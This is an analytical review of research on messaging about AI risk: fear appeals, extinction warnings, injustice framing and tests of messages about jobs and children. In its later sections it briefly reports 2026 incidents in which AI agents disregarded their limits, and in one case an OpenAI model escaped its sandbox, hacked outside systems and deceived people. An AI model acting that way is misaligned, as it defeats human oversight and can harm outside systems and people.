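The bias is a problem mainly for warnings that depend on a date. The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't give a date, and a listener can accept that superhuman AI would be dangerous without having a view on when it will arrive. A speaker can also do the arithmetic for the audience. Nearly two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, so most don't think of it as slow. They may still underestimate how much it will advance in another five years, but that would make the danger seem distant rather than impossible.

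### Dangers outside experience

Psychologists first described the self-reference effect as people's tendency to remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend the idea from memory to people's willingness to engage with an unprecedented danger, such as a takeover by AI.

Research on health warnings gives this argument some support. Researchers distinguish the severity of a danger (how bad it would be) from susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to you). Tannenbaum and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer campaign in which one version said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, and another added, "You also run that risk!" In their meta-analysis, messages that stressed personal risk changed people's intentions and behaviour even when they did little to stress severity. A warning about "humanity" that never mentions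 the listener may therefore be less effective than it could be.

Warnings about extinction can easily be made personal, because a danger to everyone includes the listener and the listener's children. Powell's 1965 experiment, one of those Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, described a threat to the listener, the listener's family or the nation. The threat to the family changed attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations in the intended direction. The threat to the nation had almost no effect, and the threat to the listener backfired. With fewer than 30 people in each comparison, this is only weak evidence that "your children" persuades better than "our species".

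A lack of precedent is harder to fix, though it may not matter as much as Trippenbach and colleagues think. In 1974 Smart and Fejer tested warnings about marijuana and about a drug that did not exist. The marijuana warnings had no useful effect on users or non-users. The warning about the fictional drug had one of the largest effects in the collection, 1.66 standard deviations among 194 people. Nobody had experience of that drug, so nobody had reason to doubt the warning. Unfamiliarity alone does not make a warning fail, although AI is somewhat more familiar than the fictional drug because people have seen plenty of films about killer robots.

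### Fear and the remedy

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is a rival explanation from communication research for why frightening messages sometimes fail. According to Witte, people who hear a warning first judge the threat, and ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether anything would help. Those who believe they can protect themselves try to control the danger, usually by following the advice, while those who see no way out try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever brought it up.

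Witte divides efficacy into two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, for instance that a vaccine prevents tetanus, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A campaigner who accepts terror management theory has reason to stop talking about death, but under Witte's model they can keep warning of the threat and add a remedy.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the pattern the model predicts. Strong fear with high efficacy appeared to change behaviour most, and strong fear with low efficacy appeared to produce the most defensiveness. The difference can be large. In one experiment from the later collection by Tannenbaum and colleagues, Wong and Cappella (2009) found that pairing a threat with a strong case for the remedy raised people's intentions by 0.81 standard deviations, while pairing it with a weak case did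 not change them. Each version had about 280 participants, counting the comparison group.

Across all 248 samples, which covered 27,372 people, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy and when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination. Messages without an efficacy statement did not backfire on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably did harm. These findings contradict the strictest version of the theory, that a frightening message without an efficacy statement will backfire.

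Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Messages that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages without that information. Telling people they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no clear difference. This last result is less secure because researchers have rarely varied self-efficacy on its own, so it rests mostly on comparisons between different studies.

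For AI, the remedy is usually a law or a treaty. Response efficacy means believing that it would make AI safer, and self-efficacy means believing that one's own letter or vote could help to pass it. If the health research carries over, campaigners who warn of extinction should spend more time explaining why their proposal would work. This is harder for MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, than for a group that wants safety tests.

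But the health research may not apply to AI. A tetanus vaccination protects the person who gets it whatever the neighbours do, but writing to a legislator about AI protects the writer only if many other people act too. About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment and society, the average effect was 0.06. AI belongs with those subjects, so 0.29 is probably too high a forecast for a warning about it.

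### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a global danger that no individual can avert. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 expert-suggested approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Members of the team describe several of them in Scientific American: telling people that 99 percent of climate scientists agree, describing floods and fires in the reader's own region, and asking people to imagine a letter that someone will read decades from now. One approach used gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

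| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer to home helped most |
| Support for climate policy | Writing to a member of a future generation helped most, by 2.6 percent; gloom lowered support among sceptics |
| Willingness to share information on social media | Gloom helped most, by 12.1 percent |
| An effortful task to get trees planted | No approach helped; gloom reduced participation |

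The figures for policy support and sharing come from *On Climate Change, We'd Rather Share Doom and Gloom Than Plant Trees*, a summary by the American advocacy group ACSH. *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) describes how gloomy messages backfired among sceptics and reduced tree planting. *Study Unearths Ways to Bolster Global Climate Awareness and Climate Action*, a release from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, confirms that none of the 11 approaches increased planting.

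A campaign that judged its messages by shares would have chosen the gloomy ones without learning whether people were willing to make an effort. The sharing task was also easy. Participants said whether they would post a tip about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, which takes one click, and the tip itself was not frightening.

Climate change differs from AI in ways that favour extinction messages about AI. People have heard about climate change for decades, and 86 percent of the participants already recognised the threat, which left little room to persuade more. Planting trees is also a private contribution, whereas AI campaigners mostly ask for political acts such as signing a petition. Still, Vlasceanu and colleagues found only small effects for everything they tried, mostly among people who were not already sceptics, so a frightening text is unlikely to convert people who think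 the danger is imaginary.

### A randomised test of fear about AI

The best direct evidence comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Johanna, who wrote it, posted the results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of these.

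| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear raised it most, then the mixed version, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it; hope had the highest average, but the differences between articles were not significant |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both raised it slightly |

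The fear article cut the share of people who called the risk extremely low to a third of its level in the control group, and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2 to 9 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people cannot take in a warning about extinction. But it doesn't show whether the same people would have responded more strongly to a warning about jobs. Existential risk came last when the Seismic Foundation tested messages against one another, and both results could be true.

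Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. Johanna also found that people were more likely to support regulation if they thought it would be effective, and that the hope article did well partly because it gave that impression. This matches what Bigsby and Albarracín found about remedies. But people who felt afraid were more in favour of a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less so. Reassuring an audience may therefore increase support for regulation while reducing support for a pause.

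These explanations are less well supported than the comparisons between groups. Johanna assigned the articles at random but could not assign the feelings, so people who were already inclined to support a pause may simply have reported more fear. Each tone had only one article, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, which is too few to detect a small difference between hope and fear. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study measured stated opinions and intentions shortly after people read the articles and did not follow up to see whether they lasted.

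### Two studies without a control group

Two other studies reported more impressive figures but used weaker methods. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. One summarised experts' concerns, another explained how AI can pursue a goal too literally, a third compared humanity to an eight-year-old choosing adults to run a company, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that opinion on AI risk is easy to influence.

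The method could have produced high figures for almost any text. Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, instead of measuring their opinions before and after. They could easily guess which answer he hoped for, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. The answer options were also skewed toward more concern, with three degrees of "more concerned", one "no change" and one "less concerned". A control group that read about something else and answered the same question would have shown how many people say "more concerned" regardless of what they read.

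Wilson's comparison of the four texts is fairer, because he assigned them at random and any pressure to please him applied to all four. The story about losing control scored highest for both concern and support for regulation, but with about 25 readers per text, chance could easily have produced the differences. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size for concern, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people's minds.

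The other study took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

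Participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most participants (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Average change in probability |
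|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

If this pattern holds elsewhere, campaigners should take the extinction argument to people who have barely heard it, rather than to audiences who follow the subject. The fall among experts came from two people, so it means little. The talk may also have affected how people described their earlier knowledge, since Kestin and Soares asked about that only afterwards.

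The people who attended were not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys that used the same wording, 70 percent of American voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Because the audience was self-selected, the starting figures are useless for estimating public opinion. The effect of self-selection on the change in opinion is harder to predict, because people who choose to hear a speaker may be unusually open to persuasion, but those who already agree can't move much further.

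There was no control group, so the rise in probability may not be due to the arguments alone. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel they ought to report more concern, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity cannot remove that pressure. They calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting account of the shift than if people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation does not show how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from social pressure. It would have helped to ask a second audience the same questions before and after a talk on another subject.

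The result is also less certain because forty people filled in only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If some left because they found the talk unconvincing, the true figure could be even lower.

### Whether to state a probability

Campaigners often quote a p(doom) to show that experts take extinction seriously. None of these three studies isolated the effect of quoting one, which would require randomly assigning people to read the same text with no figure, a low figure or a high figure. However, their data suggest some reasons for caution.

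The same estimate of extinction risk may alarm some listeners and reassure others. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question, the median answer was 5 percent. That may sound shockingly high to someone who had never considered the possibility. But the typical person at the Harvard event already put the risk near 50 percent and would have learned that most experts were far less worried. The mean in the same survey was 16.2 percent, because a minority of researchers gave much higher answers. A campaigner and an opponent could therefore honestly quote different numbers from the same survey.

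People's estimates also vary with the question. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which 9 percent of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22 percent within fifty. In a YouGov poll he also cites, 44 percent called it very or somewhat likely. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies would face little outside interference, which they note may have pushed the answers up.

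People who think extinction is likely do not necessarily worry much about it. In the Rethink Priorities survey, fewer than 10 percent of people worried a lot about AI in everyday life, although more than twice as many thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years. Wilson finds this striking and treats it as an opportunity for outreach. It could equally mean that many people can hold an alarming belief about the distant future without feeling much about it, in which case persuading them that extinction is more likely would do little for a campaign.

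### After the agent incidents

All three AI studies, the latest of which was the Harvard event, took place before the reports of rogue AI agents in mid-2026. Those reports may have made extinction warnings more believable. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 2025 they could cite it as a reason to prefer stories about chatbots and suicide to stories about AI takeover, because only the former had happened. Campaigners who warn of lost control now have real events to describe, although these fall far short of extinction.

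The incidents also help answer an objection that Wilson often heard from friends and family, that AI is just a machine without desires and so has no reason to act unpredictably. He used to respond by explaining in theory how a system pursuing almost any goal might seek resources and power. A news story about an agent that disregarded its limits is easier to follow. Johanna's fear article had less effect because readers doubted it, so a similar article might work better on readers who have seen such stories.

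The September 2026 polls cannot show whether it would, because they do not identify what caused people's opinions. It could also have the opposite effect, since someone who reads that an agent escaped, caused limited damage and was then stopped may conclude that companies can keep AI under control after all.

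## What messages about injustice do

Campaigners who accuse AI companies of wronging people hope to make their audience angry. Research on many protest movements gives this approach some support, finding that people who feel their group has suffered an injustice are more likely to act. It is less clear whether a message about AI can create that feeling, especially in people who have not suffered the harm themselves.

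### Why people protest

*Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from studies of protest by groups such as students, farmers, women and ethnic minorities. It examined three motives: a sense of injustice, identification with the group, and efficacy, the belief that the group can change its situation. These closely match the three components that Gamson found in the frames of social movements. *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) repeated the analysis with many more studies.

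| Motive | Correlation with collective action, 2008 | Correlation with intentions, 2021 | Correlation with behaviour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

If half of a group felt wronged and half protested, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about 68 percent of those who felt wronged protested, compared with 32 percent of the others. The correlation between injustice and actual behaviour is 0.25, which would make those figures about 63 and 37 percent.

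Most of these studies were surveys, which cannot show that the sense of injustice came first, since joining a protest may make people feel more wronged. In an online supplement headed *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, Agostini and van Zomeren identify only nine results on injustice that allow a conclusion about cause. Those nine results had an average correlation of 0.29 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41), so injustice does seem to motivate people, but the estimate of how much is imprecise.

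Emotions about unfairness predict collective action better than judgements of it. In the 2008 analysis, measures of felt injustice, such as anger and resentment, had a correlation of 0.49 with collective action. Other measures, most of them judgements of unfairness, averaged 0.31. A campaign that convinces people an algorithm is biased without making them angry may therefore prompt little action.

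Van Zomeren and colleagues also found that injustice predicted action better when the disadvantage came from a particular event, such as a rise in tuition fees, than when it was a lasting feature of society, such as discrimination against women. Identity predicted action equally well in both situations. If the finding about injustice holds for AI, a company's decision to copy illustrators' work or replace a call centre should rally people more effectively than the general claim that AI reproduces racism.

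All of this concerns protest by members of the disadvantaged group. A family that loses benefits because of a faulty algorithm belongs to that group, but most voters who hear about the family are bystanders. Campaigners can try to widen the group, for instance by telling voters that all working people are losing out, or they can appeal to conscience. Agostini and van Zomeren added morality as a fourth motive and found that it correlated almost as strongly with behaviour (0.35) as with intentions (0.36), although only ten results covered behaviour.

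### What the public assumes about AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit in Washington that studies how to talk about social problems, has spent several years looking for ways to explain bias in AI. In partnership with the MacArthur Foundation, its researchers first interviewed experts, advocates and members of the public about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* that several common assumptions stop people from seeing AI as a source of injustice. The institute returned to these assumptions in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

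Some people see technology as a helpful and objective tool, so they treat a harmful result as a glitch or blame whoever misused the tool. The institute calls this way of thinking "bad actors, not rigged systems". It leads people to want individuals punished and to overlook the need to regulate an industry. People also think of AI as a consumer product, so the only inequality they notice is that some can afford it and others cannot.

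People also assume that AI and humans are opposed. They worry that machines will replace them, make them lazier or take over, and they picture AI as acting by itself. According to the institute, this hides the people who choose the data, design the system and decide how to use it, so nobody seems responsible and there is nobody to accuse. Gebru and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2023 about the phrase "powerful digital minds".

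Some of these assumptions may have weakened since the interviews, now that many Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. But someone can distrust those people and still believe their software is objective.

### The messages and their effects

The institute tested 32 messages across three online survey experiments, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults. Participants had to keep a message on the screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, while a control group went straight to the questions.

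Some messages simply defined AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Others described the people involved at every stage, from those who choose the data to those who interpret the results. A "garbage in, garbage out" message explained that a system trained on biased data gives biased results. Two metaphors made a similar point, that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. Others appealed to fairness, rights and justice, described a better future, or attacked a system rigged by the wealthy or by corporations.

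The institute's methods supplement contains four graphs of the results behind its recommendations. They show the percentage change in each group's average score compared with the control group.

| Message | Belief measured | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.23% and −2.99% |
| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.75% to +7.24% |
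| Human involvement (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| Echo plus power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% |

All the changes were in the direction the institute wanted, though not all were statistically significant. The echo messages matter most for the dispute over injustice. The plain version said that "we live in a biased society" and that AI echoes its biases. The other version said that the powerful have lots of control while everyone else has very little, and that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. This second version had a larger effect, so the institute concluded that the echo metaphor works best when combined with a message about power.

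That conclusion is less certain than the two percentages suggest. The third survey had 15 groups, including the control group, with about 225 people in each. The institute compared each message with the control group, and only the version about power had a significant effect, which does not establish that it beat the plain version. The scales ran from 0 to 100. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between two groups would be about 3.7 points. The gap between the two messages was 4.75 percent of the control group's average. If that average was 65, the gap was about 3 points, which chance could explain.

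The number of tests adds to the doubt. Each survey had five sets of questions, so testing 32 messages allows at least 160 comparisons with a control group. If none of the messages worked, about eight of those comparisons would still be statistically significant by chance, and the institute describes no correction for this. The institute's stronger evidence is that several different messages about biased data moved the same beliefs in the same direction.

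The institute also asked questions closer to campaigners' goals. Participants said whether they supported letting citizens sue AI companies, requiring annual checks for bias and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. They also said whether they thought government, companies or society could reduce bias, and how much a candidate's position on AI regulation mattered to them. None of the four graphs shows an effect on these answers. The messages may have had none, or the institute may have left out results that did not bear on its advice. The published results show that a short text can teach people that AI may be biased, but not whether it makes them want a law. None of the questions measured anger, the form of perceived injustice most closely tied to protest.

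The two messages about a rigged system, which accuse someone most directly, are also missing from the graphs. The institute bases its advice to present AI as an issue of social power mainly on interviews, in which participants who read about powerful interests talked more about remedies such as data transparency and regulation of the industry. It also publishes no figure to support its advice to appeal to justice, although it says the appeal helped people in the surveys see how biased AI harms marginalised communities.

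The dates of the surveys are also unclear. The institute says they took place between July 2022 and March 2023, but also that it refined the survey messages using focus groups, which met in August 2023. Its last interviews were in August 2024, so none of the research can show how people respond now that they have heard about rogue AI agents.

### A health-care example with the risk reversed

The institute advises advocates to use concrete examples and gives three. Two of them explain clearly how a number that looks neutral can perpetuate past injustice. In policing, software trained on past arrests sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods that police already watch too closely. In child welfare, a system that counts the use of public benefits as a sign of risk can lead to the removal of more children from parents with disabilities.

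The health-care example is less reliable. In it, insurers' systems treat low past spending as a sign of high risk, so Black patients, who have spent less, are labelled high-risk and denied care. The best-known study of such a system found the reverse. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined software that used expected costs to decide which patients needed extra help. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower risk scores, and they were less likely to be offered help.

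In both accounts, sick Black patients unjustly miss out on care. But the institute has the mechanism backwards, and it cites no study of a system that works as it describes. An advocate who used the example in front of a hospital executive or a hostile journalist could lose the argument over a detail. The accurate version, in which the software rated patients as healthier because less had been spent on their care, is also easier to follow.

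### Calming fears of a takeover

The institute's most contentious advice is to tell people that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, some participants had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The statement seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control. The institute counts this as progress because it moved the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns". In the focus groups, examples of social injustice also shifted participants' attention from existential threats to preventing harm.

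Critics of extinction warnings complain that such warnings distract the public from injustice. Here, an organisation concerned with injustice recommends a message partly because it draws attention away from catastrophe. Anyone who wants the public to worry about both has reason to object to that recommendation.

There is little evidence that the message calms people. The focus groups had 36 participants and the two rounds of interviews had 100. In a separate pilot survey, 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions of it, and 21 percent said their understanding had changed. Two definitions, one of which mentioned AI's lack of consciousness, reduced people's tendency to think of AI as sentient. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so there was no control group. The large surveys included questions about whether AI could develop consciousness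 and whether it needed humans, but none about how much people feared a takeover, so the size of any reassurance is unknown.

A more basic objection is that the fact doesn't justify the reassurance, because a system can be dangerous without being aware of anything. The danger depends on what the system can do, what its training has led it to pursue and whether anyone can stop it. People who warn of extinction mostly argue that humans may fail to control very capable systems, and that argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. The institute's basic definition has a similar weakness. "Identifying patterns in large amounts of data" is a fairly good description of software that scores loan applications, but it gives a listener little idea of an agent that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer.

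*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups that reacted quite differently to warnings about AI when they heard about a real incident. In July, the firm's script failed to convince conservatives that catastrophic risk was plausible. For the August groups, it added an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), hacked outside systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings of future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering. The new script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Still, telling people who have just heard this story that the model wasn't conscious is unlikely to reassure them much.

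Reassurance might also reduce public support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more in favour of regulating it. This is only a correlation, and a person who stops fearing a takeover may start worrying about discrimination instead. FrameWorks itself warns that people who hear that AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it also lacks human prejudice. It therefore advises advocates to explain in the same message how people and their biases shape AI's results.

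Speakers can keep the useful part of the institute's advice without the reassurance. Its messages about human involvement make it clear that people build these systems and decide how to use them. A speaker can say that and add that some of those people are building systems they may be unable to control, and that they are no less responsible if the danger is large.

### Race, class and corporate power

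An injustice message can describe the victims as members of a racial group, as poor or working people, or as everyone outside a few rich companies. FrameWorks' tests do not show which works best, because many of its messages mention "Black, Brown, and low-income communities" together and no two differ only in whether they mention race. The clearest comparisons come from research on other policies.

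In 2021 the Yale political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla tested arguments for six progressive policies, including a higher minimum wage, student debt relief and Medicare for All. Some of their 5,089 participants read that a policy would reduce economic inequality, some that it would reduce racial inequality, and some that it would reduce both. The economic argument alone raised support by 2.1 percentage points, and neither argument that mentioned race had a detectable effect, according to a passage from the study quoted in Jabberwocking's *Should Democrats Emphasize Racial Justice?*

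Commentators drew different lessons from this. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* called the racial arguments "mildly counterproductive", while The Editorial Board (2021) complained that journalists had reported a backlash the researchers did not find. The Editorial Board is right about the overall result, since mentioning race had no clear benefit and no clear harm. But Slow Boring usefully points out that English and Kalla chose policies that are not specifically about race, so they did not test whether people respond to evidence of racial discrimination.

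Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025) got a different result on a subject where race is harder to separate from the problem. In *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support*, they surveyed 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County about alternatives to policing and jail. They tested four messages: one about race, one about class, one about both, and a "race/class narrative" that covered both and also accused elites of using fear to divide people. Many participants also read an opposing argument.

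| Message | How much people liked it | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Least | None detected |
| Class | More than race | None detected |
| Race and class | Close to class | Small increase |
| Race/class narrative | Most | None detected |

The message about race and class raised support for the policies by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The net share of people who moved noticeably toward the policies was 13.8 percentage points higher among those who received it than in the control group. The gain came from Black and Latino voters, and none of the messages had a clear effect on white or Asian voters.

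People liked the narrative about elites best, but it did not measurably change their policy views. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens compared it with no message, so the result does not prove that accusing elites weakened the argument. It still gives campaigners reason to be careful with polls in which people prefer messages that attack the powerful.

Neither experiment was about AI, but together they suggest that a message should name victims who fit the harm it describes. A message about facial recognition that leads to the wrongful arrest of Black men should mention race, because the discrimination is the problem. A message about wages or the concentration of wealth may do better if it sticks to economic inequality, as the class argument did in English and Kalla's experiment. White voters' reactions are the hardest to predict, because they responded to a class argument about the minimum wage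 and similar policies but to none of the messages in the study of policing and jail.

Messages that accuse AI companies have become more common in political testing. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on survey experiments with more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that the firm calls "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. One script warns that "mega-corporations" will fire everyone and keep the profits, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing one's home, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

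This is encouraging for a party that wants to attack AI companies, but the firm measured support for Democrats, not for restrictions on AI. The script also combines an accusation, a warning about jobs and a promise of generous benefits. Viewers may have responded mainly to the benefits, which would not make AI systems safer or less biased.

Blue Rose's polls suggest that blaming technology companies could win more support across party lines than blaming elites in general. Among Trump voters, 41 percent said things in America are rigged for the elite, while 47 percent said things are mostly fair. But when asked about profits from AI, 46 percent wanted limits and wanted companies to be financially responsible for the jobs that AI eliminates, while 30 percent preferred to leave profits to the free market. This is weak evidence, because the questions differ in more than whom they blame.

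British polling gives similar results. According to *UK Compass*, presenting AI regulation as "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only approach tested that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist party Reform UK. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. Like the favourability ratings in Los Angeles, these results show only which argument people prefer.

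A campaign that convinces people that AI companies are untrustworthy may not change what they want the government to do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant relation between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulating AI, after accounting for other characteristics. Support was generally high, though, which left less variation for distrust to explain.

No survey experiment has tested how messages about corporate power affect support for AI laws. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that researchers registered for June 2026, comes close. Participants watch one of three videos and are also randomly assigned to one of two conditions concerning information about capital. They then answer questions about redistribution, wealth taxes and AI regulation. Because the researchers vary the videos and the information separately, they can estimate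 the effect of each, which is not possible with the Blue Rose script.

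## What messages about jobs, children and other everyday harms do

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation and two partners asked Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act. Warnings about jobs came first and children second. Extinction came last, and inequality, the theme closest to an injustice message, also did badly. The result favours everyday harms over both of the warnings that campaigners had been arguing about since 2023.

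### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. On 20 and 21 October they surveyed 1,063 people from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They used the MaxDiff method, showing people 18 messages of similar length, four at a time, and asking them to pick the most and least compelling of each four.

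| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More "least compelling" picks than "most" | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More "least compelling" picks than "most" | People aged 35 to 44 |
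| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth |

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. The result for weapons of mass destruction does not fit that explanation well. Few Americans have any experience of such weapons, and an attack could kill enormous numbers of people, yet this theme did better than inequality or mental health. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised its scores. Another possibility is that people already know what a weapon is for, but would have to accept an unfamiliar account of how AI might kill everyone before they believed a warning about extinction.

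The messages also varied in style. For jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than an emotional story or an appeal to what other people think. One story about mental health did especially badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People picked the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst, so without that story the theme would have averaged zero.

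That one sentence accounts for the theme's whole deficit. The test shows that the sentence is weak, but it doesn't show that voters are indifferent to chatbots and mental health. The other themes were also tested with three messages each, so a clumsy sentence about extinction or inequality could have lowered that theme's score by a similar amount. Jobs and children are safer choices for a campaigner because both scored well overall, and the three messages about children all did about equally well.

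### Differences by age and vote

Messages about children appealed well beyond parents. People without children ranked the theme second, and people aged 65 and over responded most strongly. The researchers attributed the older group's response to grandparents' worries. They also regard children's safety as a concern shared by both parties.

Younger adults were more open to abstract subjects. The paper's summary says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-last of six themes for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. An organisation that recruits students has less reason to avoid the subject than one that writes to pensioners.

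These differences need further testing. If the sample divided equally into six age bands, each would have about 177 people, and the researchers also compared groups by sex, parenthood and vote. With so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. A study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning and psychology, gives another reason not to tailor messages too finely. Its statistical model explained only 8 percent of the variation in people's concern about AI. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

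### Objections to the test

All three organisations have an interest in how the public thinks about AI, and the Seismic Foundation exists to mobilise the public. Its strategy is to connect AI with things people already care about, so the result suits it. Its researchers take extinction seriously, but they wrote the extinction messages for a paper in which they argue that such messages face deep psychological barriers. A fairer test would have MIRI or ControlAI write the extinction messages and AI Now write those about inequality.

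The choice of themes matters as much as the wording. Participants in the Clearer Thinking study rated 16 concerns about AI, and gave misinformation, scams and authoritarian control much higher ratings than the rest. None of these was among the six themes in the October test. Jobs and children did best of those six, but a message about scams, which are also an everyday harm, might have beaten both. The two studies asked different questions, though, and people can find a danger worrying without wanting to sign a petition about it.

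The test had no control group, so extinction messages could have persuaded people even if they came last, as the fear article did in Johanna's experiment. The test is also more than a year old and predates the agent incidents of 2026. In Engagious's dial tests that summer, warnings of catastrophe failed to convince the conservatives who took part in July, but the August groups, who heard about a real incident, found the warnings plausible. Attention to AI has grown too. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 presentation, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues but was rising faster than any other. A new test might still put jobs first, but extinction messages would have a better chance than in October 2025.

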